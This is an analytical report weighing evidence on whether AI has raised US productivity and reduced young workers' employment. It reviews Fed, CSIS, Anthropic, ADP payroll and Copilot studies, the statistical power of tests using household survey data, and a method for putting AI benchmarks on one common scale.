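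Hiring may also have slowed because there were fewer people to hire. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, pointed out that both job creation and labour-force growth were near zero in 2025 (Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). A smaller workforce lowers output as well as hours, so it need not raise productivity, but it does if the missing workers would have held jobs with low output per hour. The Economist mentions farming and construction, where tighter immigration policy has removed many workers, and a sharp fall in temporary employment.

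For example, suppose 1 percent of all hours worked disappear, and output per hour in those jobs was half the average. Output then falls by 0.5 percent and hours by 1 percent, so average productivity rises by about 0.5 percent. A drop that large would mean losing more than 1.5 million full-time workers, and it would raise growth only in the year it happened. The headline series excludes farms, so farm workers leaving does not affect it. Immigration could plausibly account for a few tenths of a point in 2025, but probably not for an excess as large as Brynjolfsson's.

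AI investment is harder to classify, because it is an effect of AI but not the one Brynjolfsson meant. Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although this calculation does not deduct imported equipment such as chips. Building data centres also takes labour, so the spending raises productivity only if it increases output by a larger percentage than hours worked. This can happen when suppliers work existing staff and factories harder, or when the money goes to industries with high output per hour. This productivity growth could occur even if businesses gained nothing from using AI, and it could stop when investment stops rising.

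The San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure is an attempt to remove several of these influences at once. Growth in labour productivity has four parts:

growth in output per hour = more capital per hour + a more skilled workforce + harder use of workers and equipment + adjusted total factor productivity.

Over the four quarters to early 2026, output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent, according to CSIS. The last part was the 0.07 percent from the opening section, so the other three parts account for nearly all of the growth. If AI were making firms much more efficient, most of the gain should be in the last part.

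This is probably the best piece of evidence against Brynjolfsson's interpretation, but it covers only one year, and nobody directly observes how hard firms are using their workers and equipment. Unrecorded investment would also depress the adjusted measure. But Chad Syverson, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, notes in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that over a longer period ordinary total factor productivity has followed the same pattern as labour productivity, including faster growth since 2022.

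### Timing and size

The simplest objection to AI as the original cause, also made in Syverson's paper, is that the acceleration began too early. After the distortions of the pandemic had passed, labour productivity grew about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. The timing fits job changes and business formation better, since both had increased during the recovery from the pandemic.

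AI could still be contributing to productivity growth now, as its adoption rises and the original cause fades. Syverson argues that the longer fast growth continues, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important reason. Continued growth does make temporary explanations such as labour hoarding less likely, but it is weaker evidence against lasting ones, since an economy that creates more new businesses could also grow faster for many years.

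Carollo and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (number 2026-074), agree that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. In analysis mostly completed in June 2026, they find that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is one reason to expect small effects so far. They still think large and persistent productivity effects are likely in the future, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson only about how much of the gains have already arrived.

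The amount of AI use also limits how much of the growth AI can explain. The Economist reports that the share of US working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces typically find that AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 percent on tasks where people use it. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase by those gains gives an extra 0.25 to 0.5 points of productivity growth.

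The Economist calls this almost certainly too generous, since not all the time saved becomes output. But use rose over well under a year, so the full-year increase may have been larger. Without either adjustment, the upper end equals about 40 percent of Brynjolfsson's 1.3-point excess. It equals most or all of the excess if growth was 2.1 percent and the baseline 1.5 percent. AI is therefore a more credible explanation for a small acceleration than for the large one he described.

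Managers' accounts of AI's effect on productivity are mixed. In a study cited by The Economist, nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms, who reported gains, mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

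### The figures up to November 2026

Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" implies that productivity growth should have stayed high or risen after 2025. The official series has not shown a clear rise. The table shows the series in successive releases. Growth over the year in the March release is calculated from the later figures.

| Release | Latest quarter, at an annual rate | Growth over the year to that quarter | Revision to the quarter before |
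|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4.9% (Q3 2025) | 1.9% | – |
| March 2026 | 2.8% (Q4 2025) | 2.7–2.8% | 4.9% to 5.2% |
| Next release | 1.8% (Q4 2025, revised) | 2.5% | – |
| September 2026 | 1.4% (Q2 2026) | 2.2% | none |
| November 2026 | 3.6% (Q3 2026) | 2.1% | 1.4% to 2.1% |

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7 percent and hours up 0.1 percent, according to figures released on 5 November (Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Economists had expected productivity growth of 2.8 percent (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*). Growth over the year is a better guide than a single quarter, and it was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

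The November productivity figures do not reflect a GDP revision published three weeks later. On 25 November, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, with upgrades to consumer spending and to business investment, mostly related to AI (Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026)). If the whole revision applies to the businesses covered by the productivity series, and reported hours don't change, productivity growth would rise to nearly 5 percent for the quarter and from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent over the year.

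Growth was therefore a little slower by late 2026 than in early estimates for 2025, while the use of AI kept increasing. This slowdown counts slightly against the harvest interpretation. But growth had still not fallen back to 1.5 percent four years after mid-2022, which counts about equally against labour hoarding. Neither is strong evidence, because a single year of growth data is noisy.

### Testing whether heavier users gained more

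National figures provide one observation per quarter, and every explanation has to fit the same few observations. Comparing industries makes better use of the data. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have increased most in the industries that use it most. A simple version of the test fits this equation:

change in an industry's growth = a + b × its AI exposure + noise.

The test is whether *b* is positive by more than chance would explain. Anything that affects all industries equally, such as a national recession, goes into *a* and cannot be mistaken for an effect of AI. But any benefit of AI that all industries share equally also goes into *a*, so even a clearly positive *b* would not measure AI's effect on the whole economy.

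Three analyses have tried some form of this test on US data. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes describes one that economists published with the St. Louis Fed. Syverson ran another in his paper, and CSIS ran the third. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (October 2026) is a simpler comparison of one sector with the whole economy.

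| Analysis | Measure of AI exposure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed post, described by Keynes | Time that workers say AI saves them | Launch of ChatGPT to Q2 2025, relative to the 2015–2019 trend | Industries saving more time had unusually fast growth |
| Syverson, for the Economic Innovation Group | Share of firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment | 2019–2025 compared with 2007–2019 | Positive but not statistically significant |
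| CSIS | Six measures, one based on about two million Claude conversations | After 2022, with productivity data to 2024 | No measure predicted faster productivity growth or slower growth in hours |
| St. Louis Fed, October 2026 | None | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | Output per worker up 13.70% in the information sector and 2.17% overall |

The exposure measures capture different things, so an industry could easily rank high on one and in the middle on another. Time saved reflects how much people use AI and how useful they find it, although workers may misjudge the time they save. The share of firms using AI counts a firm that barely uses it the same as a heavy user of equal size. An index based on Claude conversations will score industries that write a lot of software highly, since people use Claude mainly for coding.

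The difference in periods is a limited explanation for the disagreement, because the St. Louis Fed post and CSIS both cover 2023 and 2024. If the positive correlation arose in those years, CSIS could have found it too, so the disagreement must come from the measures or the grouping of industries. If it first arose in 2025, it depends on only two quarters of data. Keynes reports that adding a third quarter strengthened the correlation slightly.

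Syverson's result is sensitive to retail, which had a large productivity acceleration despite low AI use. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that dropping it is statistically risky, and dropping a sector because it does not fit would be hard to justify. The later period in his comparison also begins in 2019, so about half of it precedes ChatGPT. Finally, he measures each sector's contribution to national growth, so large sectors influence the result more than small ones with the same acceleration.

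All these tests have low power. With 20 sectors, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or more, and it is probably much smaller. At the rates of use and gains that The Economist reports, AI would have raised national productivity by 0.6 to 1.2 percent by late 2024, or about 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year after ChatGPT's launch. Productivity in an industry with twice the average use would have grown about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year faster than average.

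Suppose that differences in AI use make industries' annual growth vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and that everything else makes it vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The true correlation between AI use and growth is then about 0.2, and a test would need around 200 industries to detect it with 80 percent power. If the effect of AI were twice as large, about 55 industries would be enough.

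CSIS argues that its null result rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. That seems right for very large effects. Its test found a clear relationship between the workers an industry had retained in 2021 and how much growth in its hours later slowed, even with AI exposure included in the analysis, so the data were good enough to detect an effect of that size. But CSIS also equates the effect it ruled out with the one that official forecasts now assume. Those forecasts cover the coming decade, so data that end in 2024 cannot test them.

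Some of the relationship CSIS found may reflect a return to normal rather than labour hoarding. Industries whose hours were unusually high in 2021 would tend to have slower growth afterwards even if the high figure was partly due to measurement error or a brief boom in demand.

The most striking growth was in the information sector, where output per worker rose 13.70 percent, 6 points above its average of 7.68 percent a year from 2010 to 2026. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. If AI caused all 6 of those points, its effect in this sector would add a little over 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker. That is almost half of the amount by which national growth exceeded its own average of 1.22 percent.

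There are good reasons to doubt that AI use explains all of it. The sector includes data centres, which need a lot of equipment and few workers. As companies build more of them, output per worker rises because there is more capital per worker and more demand for computing, even if no one else in the sector works more efficiently. The sector also includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications. Separate figures for each industry would help, since a gain in publishing would be better evidence that using AI raises productivity than a gain in data processing. One good year is also weak evidence unless we know how much the sector's growth usually varies.

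Other evidence is inconclusive. Keynes reports that Tera Allas, an adviser at McKinsey, looked for faster productivity growth among AI-adopting industries in Britain and found none. She also describes a study co-authored by the economist Jonathan Haskel, in which US software accounted for up to half of the increase in productivity growth between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024. The study takes as its starting point the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But it covers software in general, so it could be correct even if generative AI has contributed little.

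### What would support an AI explanation

The main explanations make different predictions, and several of them are testable with data that agencies already publish.

| Observation | If using AI raises productivity | If firms are releasing surplus workers | If AI investment is raising demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth once hiring recovers | Stays high | Falls back | Depends on investment |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | Rises | Changes little | Changes little |
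| Industries with the largest gains | Heaviest users of AI | Those that kept too many workers in 2021 | Builders and suppliers of data centres |
| Start of the acceleration | After adoption, so 2023 or later | About 2022 | With the investment boom |

The industry test would be more convincing with a check on earlier years. An analyst could test whether the same exposure scores correlate with productivity growth between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT. If the correlation is just as strong in those years, the industries that later adopted AI were probably accelerating for other reasons. If it appears only after 2022 and grows stronger as AI use increases, an explanation without AI would have to account for both which industries grew faster and when. A similar pattern in Britain would strengthen the case further, since American immigration policy and the American investment boom would not explain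 it.

If productivity growth returned to 1.5 percent while AI use kept rising, that would count against Brynjolfsson's claim that the gains have begun to arrive. It would not show that AI is useless, since the J-curves of earlier technologies may, as Syverson notes, have held down measured productivity for well over a decade. But anyone who explains the slowdown this way cannot also cite the strong 2025 figures as evidence that the gains have arrived, because the explanation assumes that the gains do not yet appear in the statistics.

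Data on individual firms could separate the explanations better than national or industry data. Comparing adopters with similar firms in the same industry would control for differences between industries, including how many workers they retained in 2021 and how much they sell to data centres. Humlum and Vestergaard compared employment at Danish firms this way, but they did not yet have the company accounts needed to compare revenue.

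## What size of job loss employment data can reveal

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau. According to the American Economic Association's *A Cut in the CPS Sample Size* (2024), the survey covered 60,000 households in July 2024. The agencies set the sample size to keep the margin of error on monthly changes in national unemployment at or below 0.2 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence. The survey was already close to missing that target as response rates fell, and BLS was considering cutting 5,000 households from the sample to save money.

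Even if unemployment had not changed, sampling error would move the measured rate by 0.2 points or more, up or down, in about one month in ten. The association makes a common mistake in reading this margin of error when it describes a rise from 6 to 6.2 percent as having a 90 percent chance of reflecting a real weakening of the labour market. That chance also depends on how often unemployment really rises by that much.

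A 90 percent margin of error of 0.2 percentage points implies a standard error of about 0.12 points. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, the smallest detectable monthly rise in the unemployment rate is 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.34 points. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is about 580,000 people.

The error is larger for any part of the population than for the whole, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people interviewed. A group that makes up one-sixteenth of the sample has about four times the error of the whole sample. The table applies the same assumed unemployment rate to every group.

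| Share of the labour force | Standard error of a monthly change (points) | Smallest detectable rise (points) | The same rise in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.12 | 0.34 | 580,000 |
| One-quarter | 0.24 | 0.68 | 290,000 |
| One-sixteenth | 0.49 | 1.4 | 145,000 |
| One sixty-fourth | 0.97 | 2.7 | 72,000 |

In a smaller group, the unemployment rate has to rise further before the rise is detectable, but that rise represents fewer lost jobs. Job losses concentrated in one group are therefore easier to detect than the same number spread across the economy, provided the analyst knows in advance which group to check.

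The last row represents a group roughly the size of the one that has attracted the most attention, workers in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations. Young people also have higher unemployment, which increases sampling error. The error is about 1.4 times as large at an unemployment rate of 8 percent as at 4 percent.

### Comparing more and less exposed workers

These thresholds cover sampling error only. A recession can raise unemployment by several points, so most studies of AI compare workers whose jobs are more exposed to it with workers whose jobs are less exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

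estimated effect = change among exposed workers − change among unexposed workers.

Suppose unemployment rises from 3.0 to 3.8 percent among workers exposed to AI and from 5.0 to 5.5 percent among unexposed workers. The exposed group's rate rises 0.8 points, but 0.5 points of that may reflect conditions that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of AI is 0.3 points. This assumes that without AI both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. The estimate is also noisier than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it combines four averages instead of two. If all four are equally precise, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

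Anthropic applied this method to the CPS in March 2026. Its exposure score counts tasks that language models could in theory speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Uses that assist a worker get half the weight of automated uses. Computer programmers score highest, with 75 percent of their tasks covered, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Unemployment had risen slightly more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among those who score zero, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

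As the opening section explained, Anthropic estimated that it could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. For a group making up a quarter of the labour force, that is roughly 425,000 people, or a quarter of a point on the national unemployment rate. Anthropic based the estimate on its confidence interval, but if that interval extends about 1 point either side of the result, a true difference of 1 point would have only a 50 percent chance of being detected. To have an 80 percent chance, the difference would have to be about 1.4 points, or some 600,000 people.

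Recent job losses are harder to detect this way because the main estimate averages over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. In a three-year average, a 3-point rise that began six months ago adds only half a point. A separate estimate for the last six months would avoid this problem but would be noisier.

The two groups also differ in ways that make the comparison less reliable. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average before ChatGPT, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often work in person. Another downturn that hit restaurants harder than offices could raise unemployment among the unexposed enough to hide job losses from AI among the exposed.

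Unemployment is also a poor measure for people looking for their first job. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so a computer science graduate who cannot find programming work is not counted as an unemployed programmer. Anthropic therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2 percent of them entered an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate held steady. The rate of entry into the most exposed occupations fell, averaging 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. It did not fall for workers over 25.

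The estimated 14 percent fall was barely significant, which implies a standard error of about 7 percent and a minimum detectable effect of about 20 percent. If the true fall were 14 percent, the test would detect it only half the time, and the estimates that reached significance would exaggerate it by about 40 percent on average. The real fall may therefore be smaller than 14 percent. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or returned to education.

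### What payroll records add

Payroll records cover far more workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

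Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline gap. With data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no evidence of widespread job losses.

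Even data on millions of workers can reliably reveal only fairly large effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare about 600 occupations at firms they can follow from 2018, and find that young workers' employment falls 17.9 points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 10 points, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

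The remaining noise comes from the occupations themselves, which grow and shrink for many reasons, and adding workers from the same occupations does not reduce it. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) found a severe case of this problem in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, which studied an index of AI-related hiring in European countries. Two or three countries supplied most of the information, so the effective number of independent observations was only 2.3, which raises the smallest detectable effect from the usual 2.8 standard errors to about 8.9. Their estimate linked a typical difference in the index to 0.47 points less employment growth, but the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 2.13 points.

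The payroll gap is also sensitive to education. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts it from 17.9 to 9.1 points and raises the standard error to 5.3, so the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. This control may be right if something other than AI has harmed educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But it could remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The data can't easily separate these explanations because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

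Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap came from reduced hiring. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Headcount responds slowly to a change in hiring. If 4 percent of the workers in a group leave it each month, through resignation, promotion or turning 26, a sudden and permanent 14 percent cut in hiring eventually reduces headcount by 14 percent, but only half of that reduction appears in the first 17 months. Anthropic's estimate of a 14 percent fall in entry and the 19 percent payroll gap could therefore reflect much the same change, although both figures are imprecise.

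### Whether the studies disagree

Two other studies use the CPS to look at young people. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) tracks workers as they enter and leave jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examine unemployment in the summer of 2026, arguing that AI use at work may only now be common enough to have detectable effects.

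| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CPS | Most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT | No detectable difference in unemployment; young workers' entry into exposed jobs down 14% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5–5 million payroll records a month, to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% short of keeping pace |
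| Atkinson and Yamco | CPS, 12-month averages, to September 2025 | Ages 20–24 and 25–55 in three exposure groups | Share of young people in the most exposed jobs down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
| Fairlie and Wu | CPS, June to August 2026 | Recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | No significant relative rise in unemployment |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the Economic Innovation Group's August 2025 study, by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, also found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. That agrees with the payroll data for workers of all ages combined. It is also consistent with a fall confined to people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

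The Dallas study's findings match the payroll study's on who is affected and how. Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in layoffs of young exposed workers, but fewer people moved into exposed jobs directly from outside the labour force. The fall from 16.4 to 15.5 percent is a relative decline of about 5 percent, smaller than the 13 percent the payroll study reported at the time. However, Atkinson and Yamco used a wider exposed group and a slightly different age range, and their 12-month averages take a year to fully reflect a sudden change.

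By one calculation, even if every young person missing from the jobs exposed to AI had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The Current Population Survey (CPS) can reliably detect a single month's change only if it is more than three times that size.

Fairlie and Wu's null result may be consistent with the 19 percent gap in the payroll data, because the two studies measure different outcomes. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses. A graduate who works in a shop instead of an accounting firm widens the payroll gap but isn't unemployed. Graduates who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed either, so Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader measure that includes everyone who wants a job. Graduate unemployment is nearly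 2 percentage points higher on that measure, but it had not risen significantly either.

If the CPS reaches 2,000 recent graduates a month and 6 percent are unemployed, comparing one summer with the previous one has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of about 1.2 percentage points. The detectable rise is probably larger in practice, because the CPS interviews many of the same households in consecutive months and the comparison groups add their own noise. AI could therefore have raised graduate unemployment from 6 to 7 percent without producing a statistically significant result, although a rise to 9 percent would have been obvious.

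Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll results against the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey run by the Census Bureau, and the two differ by more than sampling error can explain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percent in the payroll data and 2.2 percent in the survey. The survey's 95 percent interval runs from a gap of 5.5 percent to a gap of 1.1 percent in the other direction, which excludes the payroll figure.

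Most of the discrepancy between the payroll and survey data comes from particular industries. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 23.1 percent in the payroll data and 21.3 percent in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the payroll gap is 7.4 percent, but in the survey exposed young workers did 24.5 percent better than unexposed ones. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected the survey's weights. Without weights, the overall survey gap is 4.7 percent instead of 2.2 percent, still far below the payroll figure.

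The evidence for a large relative fall in young people's employment is therefore fairly strong in white-collar industries and weak for the economy as a whole. The payroll sample contains few small firms and a disproportionate number of exposed workers, so its 19 percent figure probably overstates the fall among all young Americans.

### Causes other than AI

The decline in young people's hiring began too early for ChatGPT to be its only cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America, a research group, cites a Census survey in which only 3.7 percent of firms still reported using AI in September 2023, almost a year after the release.

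*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) found the same problem in other data. It used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate workers' risk of claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupational groups. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk in the most exposed groups levelled off. LinkedIn profiles also showed that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

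Rising interest rates may explain much of the change. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Without interest rates in the model, exposure to AI appears to have had a large effect after the release. Once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, that effect is no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. When they accounted for earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates, the gap for young workers fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Their institution, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), notes that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

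Frank and colleagues test whether the disadvantage of exposed occupations rose and fell with interest rates. Since rates and AI use both rose after early 2022, their model could attribute an effect of AI to rates. The Stanford test would avoid that error, but it relies on estimates from before 2020. Those estimates mostly reflect how rates affect industries that produce goods, and may not apply to the office jobs hit in 2022. The two tests also cover different populations, because many new graduates can't claim unemployment insurance.

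The payroll gap has continued to widen since interest rates stopped rising, which counts against rates as the full explanation. The trend before November 2022 is a more serious problem for attributing the gap to AI. From its peak in mid-2020 to November 2022, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 13 points relative to the least exposed. At that pace, it would have fallen roughly another 19 points by June 2026, slightly more than it did. Measured against this trend, the data show no job loss from AI. If the gap would otherwise have stayed at its November 2022 level, the whole fall since then needs an explanation.

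Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the earlier fall was a return to normal after a pandemic boom in office work. By November 2022, the exposed occupations had returned to about their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a correction should have stopped there. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the main cause, and the gap also remains when they exclude technology firms. The argument is weaker against a lasting change that began during the pandemic, such as the spread of remote work.

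Managers may find it harder to train inexperienced staff remotely. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic. Its researchers compared younger and older workers in occupations with the same AI exposure. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

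In the payroll data, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, and a gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online career profiles and found that remote work accounted for much more of the relationship. The two influences are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same jobs. Only two occupations that people can do remotely are in the least exposed fifth of occupations.

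The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less exposed to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the shared rise. It could still have made the rise somewhat larger for graduates.

A later starting date for AI's effect would partly solve the timing problem. ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers now accept that meaningful effects may have begun as late as 2024. That date fits the adoption figures better, but other causes would then have to explain the decline in 2022 and 2023. Considering more possible starting dates also raises the risk of a false positive.

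*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is more informative than studies that depend on ChatGPT's launch date. Scheduled contract reviews led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others. The study divides the difference in hiring between firms with earlier and later reviews by the difference in their adoption rates. For example, if earlier reviews raised adoption by 20 percentage points and lowered average hiring by 5.8 percent, the estimated fall in hiring among the additional adopters would be 5.8/0.20, or 29 percent.

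In the study, quarterly technical hiring fell by an estimated 29 percent. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. The effects appeared within a year, and further checks made budgeting cycles and general hiring freezes unlikely explanations.

This is the best evidence among these studies that AI has reduced entry-level hiring, at least in software. It applies only to firms whose adoption depended on the review date, and other employers may have hired some of the engineers these firms did not. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the fall in young people's employment. Both results could be right, because a coding assistant may replace more of a junior programmer's work than a chatbot replaces in most office jobs.

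### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A count of the layoffs that employers blame on AI needs no comparison group, and it has no sampling error if it includes every announcement. But its accuracy depends on employers knowing and reporting the real reason for the layoffs.

Employers may have an interest in misstating their reasons for layoffs. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives cite AI for cuts really made because of poor performance, over-hiring or a need to save money. Investors may prefer a company that claims to be automating to one that admits weak sales. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of criticism. A sudden increase in AI-attributed layoffs could therefore reflect a change in what companies say rather than what they do.

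Even honest layoff reports would miss most of AI's effect on jobs if it comes through reduced hiring. Suppose a firm employs 100 junior analysts, 20 leave during the year, and it replaces only ten because AI now does some of the work. The firm has ten fewer analysts but has laid no one off. The payroll and Dallas studies both found this pattern, so a low count of AI-attributed layoffs is weak evidence that AI has had little effect on employment.

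Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI. Employers' explanations for layoffs would be more useful alongside such records. If a firm attributes job cuts to AI, an analyst could check whether it had adopted AI before the cuts and whether similar firms without AI made the same cuts.

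### Data that would shorten the wait

A larger CPS would help only modestly, since halving the sampling error would take a sample of about 240,000 households. The proposed cut of 5,000 households would raise the sampling error by about 4 percent and the smallest detectable monthly rise from 0.34 to 0.36 points, which is a good reason to avoid the cut, especially for small groups. Asking unemployed people which occupation they are seeking might be a cheaper improvement, since it would identify graduates who are looking for a programming job but have never had one.

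Several organisations could also publish more of the data they already collect. The index that Bertamini and colleagues studied measures the growth of AI-related hiring relative to all hiring, so it rises when AI-related hiring grows or when other hiring falls. They propose publishing the underlying counts, to show which of the two had changed, though the counts would not show why.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would be frequent records of every job in the economy, with each worker's age and occupation. These records would show whether the payroll gap exists outside ADP's clients. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes updates from the ADP sample, so the delay before publication can be short. But complete records would still contain noise from occupations growing and shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, and they would not show which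 firms use AI.

Linking payroll records to the date when each firm adopted AI would probably shorten the wait most. Analysts could then compare people of the same age and occupation at firms that adopted earlier and later, which would remove much of the noise that affects whole occupations. The Stanford team can't yet make this link because ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous. Adoption dates alone would not be enough, because firms that are growing or planning cuts may adopt AI sooner. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, contract reviews addressed this problem because they shifted adoption dates for reasons unrelated to firms' hiring plans. A company could achieve the same by introducing AI tools to its offices in random order, and analysts could compare hiring at the offices each month as the payroll data arrived.

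## Detecting a change in the pace of AI progress

Benchmarks, which are sets of test problems for AI models, provide data as soon as someone tests a new model, so they should show an acceleration in AI progress long before any economic series does. But benchmark data is noisy because companies release models at irregular intervals, some test questions are faulty, and few tests are hard enough for the newest models.

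### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is little use for measuring the pace of AI progress over several years. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent, and at both ends large differences in ability hardly change the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks. Three of its five authors work at the research group Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

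They give each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems.

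For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 (2023) and 2.65 for GPT-5 (2025). On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, the formula gives them scores of 18 and 84 percent. On WinoGrande, an older and easier test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it gives 83 and 93 percent. The same gain in capability raises the score by 66 percentage points on the invented benchmark but only 10 on WinoGrande.

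The team had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models, about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and test, and searched for the values of C, D and α that best fit them. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time.

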